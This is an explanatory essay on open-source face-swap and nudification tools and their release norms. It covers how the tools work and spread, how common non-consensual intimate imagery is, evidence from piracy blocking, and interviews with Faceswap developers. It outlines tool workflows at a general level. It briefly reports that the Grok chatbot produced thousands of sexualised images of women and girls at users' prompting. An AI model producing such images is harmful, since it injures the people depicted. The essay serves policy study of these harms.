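# What the history of open-source face-swap tools teaches about releasing dual-use AI

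## What are face-swap and nudification tools, and how do they reach users?

A face-swap tool puts one person's face on another person's body in an image or video. A nudification tool, or nudifier, turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Both produce "deepfakes", which are pictures, video or sound made or altered with machine learning to look or sound real. Film artists, satirists and researchers use face-swap tools, but so do people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Face-swap tools are therefore "dual use", meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

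Before AI, faking a sexual image took Photoshop, time and skill (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). In December 2017, journalists found Reddit users making face-swapped nude images of famous women. Their forum, r/deepfakes, had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. In December 2025, users of the social network X prompted Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares the two episodes, noting that the technology had moved from hobbyists' programs to large company models but the targets were still mostly women.

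Much of the software that appeared between those dates was free for anyone to download, so its history is a test of release norms, the shared expectations about what developers publish, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

### Code, weights and forks

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute its code. Developers publish it on code hosts such as GitHub, where others can make a fork, a copy that they develop separately. Programmers routinely fork projects, and a project can remain available through its forks after its original page is gone.

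An AI tool needs both code, which sets the order of the calculations, and weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. An image model with random weights produces only noise. Someone who has the code but not the weights must gather training images, find the hardware and repeat the training, which for a large image generator is beyond most people. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. It runs on the user's own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used.

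### Three generations of tools

The earliest face-swap programs could be distributed as code alone, because users trained the models themselves. DeepFaceLab, which went online in 2018, is a well-documented example. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe its workflow in *DeepFaceLab*. The user starts with two videos, one showing the face to insert and the other showing the scene that will receive it. The program finds, aligns and crops the faces in every frame, then trains a model for that pair of people. In the simpler of its two designs, one encoder compresses every face from both videos into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, one per person, learn to rebuild faces from those numbers. Because both people share the encoder, the numbers come to represent what the faces have in common, such as pose and expression, while each decoder learns one person's appearance. To make the swap,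 the program encodes one person's face from a frame and rebuilds it with the other person's decoder. It then pastes the new face back, matches the skin tone and sharpens the result.

Training a model took hours. Petrov and colleagues allowed about three hours per model in a comparison with rival programs, using a single gaming graphics card and faces only 96 pixels square. More careful work took longer. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) trained a DeepFaceLab model for 100,000 rounds on faces from its own recordings, then for another 100,000 rounds on each new session. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) notes that early methods of this kind also need a large amount of data on both people. Actors and singers were easy targets because hours of footage of them were online.

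*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) tested how hard it is for beginners to make a deepfake. University students had two hours to make a video of a particular man speaking a sentence he had never said. Of 39 participants who had to find their own tools, 23.1% succeeded. When 29 of them came back and received tools and tutorials, 58.6% did. Some of that rise may come from practice or from weaker participants not returning, but finding the right tool had also been the biggest obstacle in the pilot runs. Human examiners judged every finished video to be fake. The task combined video with cloned speech, so the success rates don't carry over directly to silent sexual images.

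With the next generation of tools, users no longer had to train a model. The developers train one in advance on many faces, and the user supplies a single photo of the person to imitate. Deep-Live-Cam is the best-known example. Creative Bloq's *OK, this viral AI live stream software is truly terrifying* described it, when it was trending on GitHub in 2024, as a way to wear anyone's face in a live video stream. The software index ecosyste.ms dates the project to September 2023 and records an open-source licence and new code as late as November 2026. Mehta and colleagues list earlier research code that also needed no training on either person, so the newer tools changed the packaging rather than the idea. These tools depend on ready-made weights, and Deep-Live-Cam cannot swap faces without a weights file called inswapper_128.

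The third generation overlaps with the second but developed from general image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. These became widely available as open weights in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion. A general model can draw people, but not a private individual who wasn't in its training data. Users solve this with fine-tuning, further training that adapts a released model to a new purpose. According to Kamachee and colleagues, DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, could teach a model one person's likeness from three to five photos. A lighter method, the LoRA adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the new likeness or ability in a small add-on file. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, puts the requirement at 20 to 30 existing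 images, as little as 15 minutes and an ordinary consumer computer. Users can also skip this training and have the model repaint only part of an existing photo, which is called inpainting. Open-weight video models such as Wan followed in 2025.

Kamachee and colleagues write that early misuse of image generators mostly involved celebrities. Once a few photos were enough to make a fake, anyone with pictures in a school yearbook or on social media could become a target. Fine-tuning a model still takes some skill, but customers of a nudification app don't need it. They upload a photo and receive a fake nude within minutes. Such apps predate the big image generators, since DeepNude did the same thing in 2019.

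### Legitimate uses

Petrov and colleagues report that visual-effects artists use DeepFaceLab and that one is among its authors. By 2020, videos that artists had made with it, many of them spoofs, had drawn more than 100 million views. The program also produced fake footage for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition backed by Facebook and Microsoft to build software that recognises fakes. *Practical Digital Disguises* describes using face swaps to protect patients' privacy, by replacing their faces in recordings with those of invented characters. Consenting adults can use the same programs in sexual work, for instance when a performer wants to hide her face.

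The same face-swap program can produce art or abuse, depending on whose face is used, what the scene shows and whether the people in it agreed. None of this can be determined from the code. Nudifiers, by contrast, have one function, which is to make the person in a photo appear naked, and they work without that person's knowledge.

### From dataset to payment

A face-swap program on GitHub reaches few people by itself. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map what else is needed to reach users, and identified eleven categories of technology in five roles.

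| Role | Categories |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces (apps, websites, chatbots) |
| Distribution | Distribution channels, such as social media and dedicated sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers |
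| Monetisation | Payment processors |

Some early developers trained their models on sexual images that were mainly of women, which is why DeepNude could not produce images of men. Large general-purpose datasets scraped from the web also contained pornography and, in some cases, known images of child abuse. Developers train models on such data, then publish the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face and Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues describe modifiers who download a model, fine-tune it for sexual content and upload the variant, which others download and modify again. Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters in 2024, for all kinds of purposes.

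App builders come next in the chain, and they rely on other companies for most of what they need. When the publication Indicator examined 85 nudification websites in 2025, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some customers find tools through creation communities, which teach beginners which one to use, the step that proved difficult in Mehta and colleagues' pilot runs. Search engines also lead people to deepfake sites. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches pairing public figures' names with the word "deepfake", and 99.69% of them returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. Advertising may matter most for the commercial services. The analysis firm Graphika followed 34 of them and counted 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, after a year in which spam links to such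 services had multiplied on Reddit and X. App stores list some of the apps, and customers pay by card or cryptocurrency. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general in the United States asked payment firms to stop serving the sellers.

Kamachee and colleagues locate the bottleneck in this chain at the developers and the model-sharing sites, because few developers can train a capable model and few sites distribute the variants, whereas there are many apps and individual users. The argument is plausible for people who run models at home but untested for commercial apps. Ding and colleagues point out that the apps don't disclose which model they run and that nobody has yet studied the connection between the apps and the models. A nudifier might use an open-weight model, a private one or paid access to a company's closed model. Grok's images did not come from a downloaded model.

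The same uncertainty applies to an earlier account. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) uses its title as a name for open-source face-swap models together with the nearly 200 nudification programs that, in the paper's view, build on them. Ding and Suresh contend that official guidance, which they judge by a 2024 report from the US standards institute NIST, assumes a trustworthy model and a malicious user. One remedy based on that assumption, blocking forbidden words in a prompt, does nothing against a program whose only input is a photo. They write that nudifiers are themselves malicious because they were built solely for nudification. This argument is convincing for DeepNude and its successors, but it fits DeepFaceLab less well, given the film and research work described above. A policy that treats both alike will either leave nudifiers unrestricted or restrict artists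 too.

Ding and Suresh also object that labels don't prevent the harm done by many sexual deepfakes, which injure the person they depict even though they deceive no one. These deepfakes carry a watermark, the words "AI-generated" or a caption saying that it isn't really the person shown. Much official effort still goes into watermarks and detection, on the theory that fakes do damage by deceiving people.

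### Victims and prevalence

Ding and Suresh list psychological and physical harm, damage to reputation, financial cost and broken relationships among the injuries to victims. Many victims also withdraw from public life online. Other people withdraw before they are targeted, and some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their photos from yearbooks for this reason. Women bear more of this harm than men do. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) attributes the difference to sexual double standards, under which even a fabricated image can lead to a woman being shamed and ostracized in a way that men are not. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that fabricated images increasingly show private individuals, often classmates or colleagues.

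Estimates of how many people this happens to depend heavily on what is counted. The most quoted figure in the field comes from the firm Deeptrace, which reported in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. That figure covers the videos Deeptrace could find at a time when few people made deepfakes for any other purpose. It measures the share of videos, not the number of victims, and it can't be applied to the web after 2022, when synthetic images of all kinds became common.

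*Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* cites a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in which 2.2% of respondents across ten countries said that someone had made AI-generated intimate imagery of them. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people, also by Umbach's team, in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind, with or without AI. The 2.2% figure is probably too low for today, because the tools have improved since then and victims who never learn of an image can't report it.

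The newest figures for children are higher. UNICEF estimates in *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, as many as one in 25 in some of those countries. UNICEF extrapolated the total to the population from interviews with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country.

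Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. Among those whose sexual images someone had shared without consent, 26% said that AI had played a part (margin of error 17% to 35%). Such sharing had happened to 6.4% of the whole sample, so the AI cases come to about 1.7% of all respondents. The survey leaves out fakes that someone made but didn't share. Its phrase "any AI" is also broad and could cover an altered voice.

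Among victims of image sharing in that survey, boys were more likely than girls to report that AI was involved (37.5% against 19.7%). But many more girls had their images shared, so the gap is much smaller as a share of all children, at roughly 1.9% of boys and 1.5% of girls. These figures rest on perhaps 18 boys and 13 girls. Culture Reframed's summary of the ten-country survey also reports more victimisation among men. Counts of images, however, show far more girls and women. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025, and 25 of the 26 members of Congress whom the American Sunlight Project found on deepfake sites in 2024 were women. Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a survey counts each person once, however many images exist, and includes jokes and threats that never reach a public website, while image counts reflect what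 circulates and what its audience wants.

The Internet Watch Foundation counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The rise is evidence that video tools had become usable, but the percentage increase (over 26,000%) is so large mostly because the 2024 count was so small. The counts also include only videos that people reported or the foundation's analysts found.

*AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent source on the people who make these images. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2% of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake, and 18% had deliberately watched one. Current and former partners were the most common targets. Creators most often said that they wanted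 to experiment with the technology or to show off, though 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Because these figures are self-reported, the true rates may well be higher. The motives matter for restricting the tools, because a small obstacle may deter someone who is merely curious but would not stop someone determined to ruin a former partner.

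## How can we tell whether a restriction reduced misuse?

A restriction on a face-swap or nudification tool can affect whether the tool is available, how much people use it, how many images they make, and how much harm those images do. Companies and governments usually restrict availability, but their aim is to reduce harm. Availability can fall sharply with little change in use, because many users already have a copy or soon find another. Use can fall more than the number of images if the people who stop are those who made few. Even the number of images is an imperfect guide to harm, because one fake passed around a school may do more damage than a hundred that only their maker sees.

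### What the common measures count

No single measure covers all four outcomes.

| Measure | Closest to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and model counts | Availability | Private copies; whether anyone uses the files |
| Downloads | Availability and first use | Repeat use; copies passed on by other routes |
| Web traffic | Use of online services | Software on people's own machines; visits that produce no image |
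| Hotline reports | Images in circulation | Images that nobody finds or reports |
| Victim surveys | Harm to people | Victims who never learn of the image; which tool made it |

Counts of models are hard to interpret, though they are easy to collect. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. The words included "realistic" and "girl", which may also appear in the names of models unrelated to abuse. To compare video models, they counted search results for sexual content in general, because searching for NCII itself raises legal and ethical problems. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it would be a poor test of a ban on real people's likenesses, because sexual images of invented people could increase while NCII declined.

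Download figures can overstate misuse. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that put downloads of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress the person in a photo at more than 705 million. That is nearly a tenth of the world's population, so it can't be a count of abusers. It must include repeat installations and people who wanted the app for something else or never used it. Web traffic is also hard to interpret, because some visitors to a nudifier leave when they see the price, while others make dozens of images.

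Hotline reports concern actual material, but they also depend on how hard people look for it. Reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues point out that this total combines AI-made abuse images with grooming guides, nudification apps and other material. Better detection by a few large platforms could also raise the total even if abuse did not increase.

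Victim surveys come closest to measuring harm, and they reveal far more of it than public records do. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of known school cases that covers about 600 students worldwide, whereas UNICEF's survey-based estimate was 1.2 million children in just 11 countries. But surveys are an imprecise way to judge a particular ban. The Australian survey described earlier had such a wide margin of error that a second survey of the same size could easily have missed a ban cutting the share of victims who reported AI involvement by a quarter.

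Whichever metric is used, comparing misuse before and after a restriction is not enough, because the tools have been improving and spreading all along. Suppose the number of images made per year would have doubled without a restriction but rose by only half with one. The restriction prevented a quarter of the images that would have been made that year, even though the count still rose. Researchers handle this by comparing people or places that a restriction affected heavily with others it affected less. Few such comparisons exist for NCII. Ding and colleagues complain that existing measures are hard to evaluate against one another because they target different technologies in inconsistent terms, and compare the result to whack-a-mole.

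### Displacement

The difficulty behind that metaphor is displacement, the movement of users from a restricted channel to another one. Its effect can be written as a simple product:

**fall in misuse = share of misuse that ran through the restricted channel × share of that misuse not displaced**

Suppose that 60% of all misuse happens through one website, and the site closes. If 70% of that misuse moves elsewhere and 30% stops, total misuse falls by 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 18%.

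Partial figures would be misleading. The closed site's own statistics would show a fall of 100%. For every 100 images made before the closure, its rivals' output would rise from 40 to 82, so a reporter who looked only at the rivals might conclude that the closure had failed. The formula also implies that closing a channel that carries 10% of misuse can't reduce the total by more than 10%, even if all its users give up.

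The formula assumes that the restriction closes the channel completely, that displaced users make as many images as before, and that nobody else changes their behaviour. Any of these assumptions may be false. News of a ban might frighten users of other sites or advertise the tool to people who had never heard of it. For most real restrictions on nudifiers, we don't know either of the two shares.

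### The futility argument and the friction reply

A common objection to removing open-source software is that anyone who wants it can still get a copy from a fork or another site, so removal inconveniences honest users without stopping anyone else. Many developers of early face-swap tools held some version of this view. Kamachee and colleagues call it the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and also apply it to companies, which might see little reason to add safeguards to a model once another firm has released one without them.

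Copies of a removed tool often remain available, but that doesn't show that removing it was futile. Removal would be futile only if nearly everyone who would have used the removed version looked for a copy, found one and got it working. In the formula, displacement would have to be close to 100%.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that restrictions work through friction, meaning they add time, skill, cost or risk to misuse without making it impossible. They expect friction to matter here because a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers, many with little technical skill. They add that safeguards prevent some accidental harm, keep abusive uses out of the mainstream and give lawmakers a clear act to punish, which is deliberately getting around a safeguard. The deepfake experiment with university students gives some support to the friction argument, since finding the right tool was the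 biggest obstacle in its pilot runs. But a commercial nudifier requires no skill, and a link from a friend can remove the need to search for one.

They also argue that early releases shape what follows. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images released in March 2022. A researcher found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and its maintainers issued a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. This is a good argument for acting before release, but it also partly supports the futility argument, because cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it.

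### What happened when governments and companies restricted piracy

Kamachee and colleagues cite online piracy, where illegal copies are always available somewhere, as evidence that friction works. They report that removing links to pirated material from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14%. Their source is *What the Online Piracy Data Tells Us About Copyright Policymaking*, a 2023 memo by Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Smith argues for stronger enforcement in the memo, and his figure of "more than 14 percent" comes from one study of one product, e-books.

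In *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, Reimers (2016) studied publishers that had hired a company to find pirated copies of particular titles, demand their removal and have search engines drop the links. Reimers compared changes in sales of the protected titles with changes in sales of other titles. E-book sales rose by more than 14%, though accounts of the research range from 11% to 15.4%. The higher figure comes from a draft quoted by TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about piracy. The draft also found no significant effect on other formats. Most of the gain came from preventing casual copying rather than professional piracy, as we would expect if friction mainly deters casual users. But the company had files removed as well as links, so the gain can't be credited to search engines alone.

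Sivan, Smith and Telang isolated the effect of search rankings in a randomised experiment, reported in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2019). They gave American participants $20 each, let them choose a film and asked them to find it online with a custom search engine. Without telling the participants, they showed some of them ordinary results, moved legal sellers to the top for others and moved pirate sites to the top for the rest. The share who obtained the film legally was 80% with ordinary results, 94% with legal sellers first and 57% with pirate sites first.

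Listing legal sellers first influenced even people who seemed set on piracy. Among those whose first search terms suggested that they wanted a pirated copy, 4 of 12 ended up with a legal one when they saw ordinary results, compared with 15 of 17 when legal sellers came first. The groups were tiny, and everyone had been given enough money to buy a copy, so the experiment is convincing evidence of the effect's direction but weak evidence of its size outside the laboratory.

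British court orders against piracy sites more closely resemble the restrictions that governments and companies place on nudifiers. The orders required internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular pirate site, in 2012, 19 more video sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The films stayed online, and anyone could get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records from a company that tracks volunteers, with 24,620 people in the 2014 data. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the study compared people who had relied heavily on the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them.

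Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 produced no lasting increase in the use of legal services. Its users visited other pirate sites more often, and some turned to VPNs. When 53 sites were blocked, affected users increased their visits to paid streaming services by 7 to 12% and also made fewer visits to pirate sites that were still open. The block on 19 sites had a similar effect on legal viewing, but VPN use grew, and visits fell only at unblocked cyberlockers, which store pirated files for download, and not at unblocked torrent sites, which help users download files from one another. An earlier version of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* reports that after the 19-site block, the lightest users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid streaming by 3.5% and the heaviest by 23.6%. Danaher and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Pirate Bay block mainly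 to the effort of searching. Most users already know another site when one disappears, but when dozens disappear they have to find and learn to trust an unfamiliar one.

In 2012, average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay among its heaviest users fell from about 231 to 12, while their visits to other sites of the same type rose only from 80 to 103. Either these people pirated much less than before or they needed fewer visits to get the same films. We can't tell which from the data, because the tracking company counted a browsing session as one visit whether the user downloaded ten films or none. People selected for unusually heavy use in one period also tend to use less in the next. The study is therefore better evidence that these users did not switch to legal viewing than that they kept pirating as much as before.

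Research on piracy also fits the pattern that narrow measures do little. According to the review in Danaher and colleagues' paper, a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay did not reduce total piracy for long, and when Kino.to, a German directory of pirated films, was closed, new sites replaced it. By contrast, closing Megaupload, which stored the files themselves, raised film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5%. Effects can also fade. A Swedish law that made it easier to pursue file-sharers raised music sales by 36% for six months, but weak enforcement then let sales return to normal.

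Much of this work comes from one research centre at Carnegie Mellon that accepts gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. Both Sivan and colleagues and Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose the gifts and state that the funder had no control over the research. The conclusion that courts should block more sites suits the film industry, but other teams' work supports the finding that blocking a single site achieves little.

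### How far the comparison with NCII holds

Most of the piracy studies measure success by purchases of a legal substitute, such as a Netflix subscription. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute to buy, so the studies' headline percentages have no equivalent for NCII and should not be read as forecasts of how much abuse a ban would prevent.

The lack of a substitute could increase or reduce displacement. Determined users have more reason to keep searching because they have nothing else to turn to. Curious users may lose interest, which is a complete success if the goal is preventing NCII, although a pirate who stopped watching films would not increase film sales. The survey of people who make sexual deepfakes found both types, so the images that friction prevents may not be the most harmful ones.

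Piracy also requires repeated access, because people keep wanting new films and a block has another chance to work each time they search. Nudification websites are similar, since customers must return for every image. But a person who has already downloaded the program and its weights can go on making images of new victims for years, and no later removal will interrupt them. The piracy evidence therefore applies better to online services, and to people who have not yet downloaded anything, than to existing users of open-source tools.

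The lesson about single sites probably carries over best, because it depends on how easily users can find an alternative, not on whether a legal one exists. Researchers could test it by using a browsing panel like the British one to record visits to nudification websites before and after a ban, although this would not detect images that people make with software on their own machines.

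## How did the first open-source developers try to prevent misuse?

The developers of the first face-swap tools mostly relied on persuasion or did nothing, though they could have made their tools harder to misuse before anyone else did. The Faceswap project published a statement against sexual uses and refused to help people who wanted to make sexual videos. Its rival, DeepFaceLab, sent users who needed help to the forum of Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes.

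### From a Reddit post to two projects

An anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted the original program in the forum of the same name. On 15 December 2017, another person put a copy on GitHub. That copy has 1,006 forks, according to ecosyste.ms. A group of enthusiasts soon started a second repository because the owner of the first had left simple bugs unfixed for days. They named it after the Reddit user and offered to hand it over to him if he ever wanted it. The commit history shows that it was running by 26 December, when Faceswap's documentation was updated.

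An early version of Faceswap's page had no ethics statement. It offered a package of training images and a trained model. Under the heading "For haters," the developers wrote only "Sorry, no time for that." *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes the original code as one of the earliest controversial repositories of its kind on GitHub, because it quickly started a public debate about disinformation and sexual privacy.

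The developers later added a manifesto. They wrote that Faceswap was "not for creating porn", nor for changing faces without consent or hiding that a face had been changed. They listed experiments with AI, political commentary and films as proper uses, and promised "zero tolerance" of unethical ones. To explain why they had published the code, they wrote that these techniques had been "like black magic" to anyone without advanced training, and that now anybody could learn by trying them. A later version of the statement replaced "porn" with the vaguer "inappropriate content". The developers had at first written that people *could* misuse the software, but the book version, Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, says that Faceswap "has been used in unethical and disreputable ways".

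DeepFaceLab began in 2018 as a fork of Faceswap, according to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021). DeepFaceLab's page listed useful links, including Mr. Deepfakes, described as "the biggest NSFW English community" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual). The list also offered celebrity facesets, collections of face images prepared for training, which saved users much of the work of gathering images of a famous person. Another link led to a Telegram group for anonymous discussion, with a reminder to hide one's phone number.

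Mr. Deepfakes hosted sexual deepfakes and ran a forum where members taught one another to make them. Ding and colleagues report that many members had come from r/deepfakes after Reddit's ban. Parts of the forum were devoted to help with models and datasets. In their 2020 paper on DeepFaceLab, Perov and colleagues called Mr. Deepfakes the most famous forum for discussing the technology but did not mention the people in its videos.

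It is less clear whether the same people ran both DeepFaceLab and the site Mr. Deepfakes. Ding and Suresh write that DeepFaceLab's creators also built the site, but the later paper by Ding and colleagues mentions only "direct ties" and the link on GitHub. The DeepFaceLab paper lists "Mr. dpfks" as an author, a name that resembles the site's but doesn't prove who that person was. The GitHub link is well documented, though DeepFaceLab's developers had removed it from the project's page by the time its owner archived the repository in November 2024.

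In 2020, Rachel Winter and Anastasia Salter studied the open-source deepfakes community through posts on Reddit and GitHub. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), by Widder, Nafus and colleagues, reports that Winter and Salter found a tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. Winter and Salter concluded that the deepfakes project had deliberately spread to places with little moderation. That conclusion fits DeepFaceLab's use of Mr. Deepfakes, but it fits the later Faceswap less well, because Faceswap's leaders wrote their own rules and banned people who broke them.

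### Eleven interviews

Widder and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs, studied how members of one open-source deepfake project reasoned about the ethics of their work. They don't name the project, but its history, public statement and support channels match Faceswap's.

The project's leaders gave David Gray Widder, the first author, permission to recruit in their community and helped him write the invitation. One of them posted it on the project's server on Discord, a chat service. Eleven people completed interviews, all of them men and most from the United States and Europe. The most common age group was 35 to 44. They had a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. Some wrote or tested code, some helped users or moderated discussions, and others used the software as hobbyists or professionals. Most interviews were online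 calls of about an hour, but two were by text chat. Widder also observed the chat rooms and the work on GitHub. The researchers then sorted what people had said into themes, rereading the transcripts and adding new themes as they appeared.

The study is good evidence of how these eleven men justified their choices. It can't show how common their views were among developers, because the researchers chose the project for its public stand on ethics and its members' unusual willingness to discuss the subject. DeepFaceLab's developers might have answered very differently. People who used Faceswap to make sexual videos also had good reason not to volunteer, since the community's rules banned even mentioning it. Widder and colleagues add that what people say in interviews may not match what they do.

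### Refusing to help

Faceswap's leaders considered refusing support their best sanction against misuse. The threat mattered because the program was hard to use. Users had to train a model themselves, as with DeepFaceLab, and an early help page for Faceswap warned that the project was "not yet ready to use for non technical people". More than 500 users were often online at once in the project's chat rooms and forum, where they could ask for advice. In August 2019 the developers closed the GitHub page where users had been helping one another and directed them to a forum that the project ran.

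Under the written rule, anyone who even discussed sexual content would be banned immediately, although leaders often talked a case over in private first. They applied the rule to consensual material too. One leader told Widder and colleagues that he did not object to pornography but would not investigate whether a user's footage showed a willing wife or a neighbour's child. Other members had different limits, and one thought it acceptable to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent as long as the maker kept it private.

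Refusing support could reduce misuse only among people who needed help, revealed what they wanted it for and couldn't get it elsewhere. Some beginners do need help. In the first session of the student experiment by Mehta and colleagues, half of the 28 requests for help were about getting code to run, and about one in seven were about which tool to use. But a Faceswap user could ask the same technical questions without mentioning sex, and one leader admitted that people making sexual videos were "not going to tell us". Anyone the leaders banned could go to Mr. Deepfakes, where members openly gave the same kind of help. Many of those refused support therefore probably got it elsewhere, though nobody has measured how many.

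The leaders also didn't always enforce their rule when they could. One of them sometimes learned from crash logs, the reports a program produces when it fails, that people were making pornography with Faceswap. He acknowledged to Widder and colleagues that he could arguably ban those users on the spot, but he tried not to read that part of the logs because he wanted the technical information to improve the software.

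### Why they did not go further

Many participants believed their licence left them no choice but to allow any use. Faceswap's leaders had released their code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which protects what the free-software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. One participant said of that decision, "There is no takesies-backsies." He was largely right, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Others feared that a restrictive licence would drive away volunteers and "kill the project".

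But the leaders had chosen the GPL themselves, and it restricted them less than they thought. It lets developers add a filter, although users are free to remove it. It also doesn't require developers to answer questions, so the leaders could refuse support without violating open-source principles.

Open code can protect users from some harms. A participant recalled a closed-source face-swap app whose developer had hidden software in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Other programmers can find such software when the code is public. Widder and colleagues contrast these harms, which come from how a program is built, with harms that come from how people use it. Reading Faceswap's code won't reveal who is making a sexual video of a former partner, because the program is working as designed.

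Another common view was that the software is only a tool. Participants compared themselves to the makers of Photoshop and to paint makers, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. The comparison is reasonable for a program with as many uses as Faceswap, but developers still influence which uses are easy. Widder said in *Episode 4*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, that you could throw a gun like a frisbee, but it would make a bad frisbee. DeepFaceLab's developers offered celebrity facesets and a link to a forum for sexual deepfakes on the project's page, which made that use easier than others, however neutral the code was.

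Participants also considered the spread of deepfakes inevitable. They said that if their project shut down, people would use a competitor. One leader even made this argument about a probable attempt to use the project's software to influence an election, saying that those responsible would otherwise have found another app. The first GitHub copy had more than a thousand forks, so nobody could have withdrawn the original code.

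The effect of closing a particular project would have depended on how many people used it and how easily they could switch to another. DeepFaceLab's developers claimed on its page that more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with their program. This was advertising, and the figure may be far too high. If it was roughly right, Faceswap's leaders could fairly argue that closing their project would change little, but it would be harder for DeepFaceLab's developers to make that argument. Faceswap's share of the responsibility is also larger than its share of the videos, because DeepFaceLab grew out of Faceswap's code.

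In the interview with the Open Source Initiative, Widder replied that software improves because people work on it. Open-source projects are usually short of volunteers, so a developer who stops contributing can slow a tool's development even if others carry on. Some participants accepted that restrictions would delay the technology but dismissed the delay as ineffective. A year's delay would still have been useful, even if the technology arrived in the end, because it would have spared some of the people whom users targeted that year.

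Their last main argument was inoculation, the idea that people who have seen many deepfakes will stop trusting video blindly. Perov and colleagues made a similar case for publishing DeepFaceLab, arguing that it was better for the public to know what the technology could do. They also quoted other researchers' warning that suppressing such methods would confine them to a few experts and could "potentially blindside policy makers". Open code has helped researchers study fakes. Idiap, for example, used a program descended from the original code to make *DeepfakeTIMIT*, a database of face-swapped videos of 32 people.

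But more suspicion is not always better. Mehta and colleagues describe how opponents of Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, dismissed a real video as a deepfake when he released it after months out of public view. Inoculation, like a label, can at best protect the viewers of a sexual deepfake, not the person it shows. According to Ding and colleagues, early deepfakes were often unrealistic but still did extreme harm to the people in them.

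The same objection applies to participants who thought amateurs' fakes were too poor to raise serious ethical problems. Their argument also conflicted with the project's goals, since its leaders were trying to make the results more realistic and wanted machine learning to be as accessible as possible.

The technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke, discussing the study, asks whether justifications like these are "comforting fictions". That seems a fair description of the inoculation argument as a defence against sexual deepfakes. The inevitability argument is stronger in Faceswap's case, because a popular competitor was available.

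### Why they rejected filters and watermarks

The leaders had discussed adding an image-recognition filter to stop the program from producing pornography. They had also considered a watermark, visible or hidden in the file, to identify each video as a deepfake. A watermark would have done little for victims of sexual deepfakes, for the reason just given, so the filter was more important.

Many participants saw "no point" in either measure, because anyone can read open-source code and remove the part they dislike. One said that online deepfake services can filter nude pictures because users must send their photos to the company's server, while Faceswap runs on the user's own computer. Some also objected on moral grounds, feeling that forced restrictions would "actively invade" people's systems.

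One leader told Widder and colleagues that if he filled the program with restrictions, someone would publish a fork without them and everyone would move there. The new community would have no ethical guidelines or moderators, so the restrictions would have weakened the only influence the leaders had.

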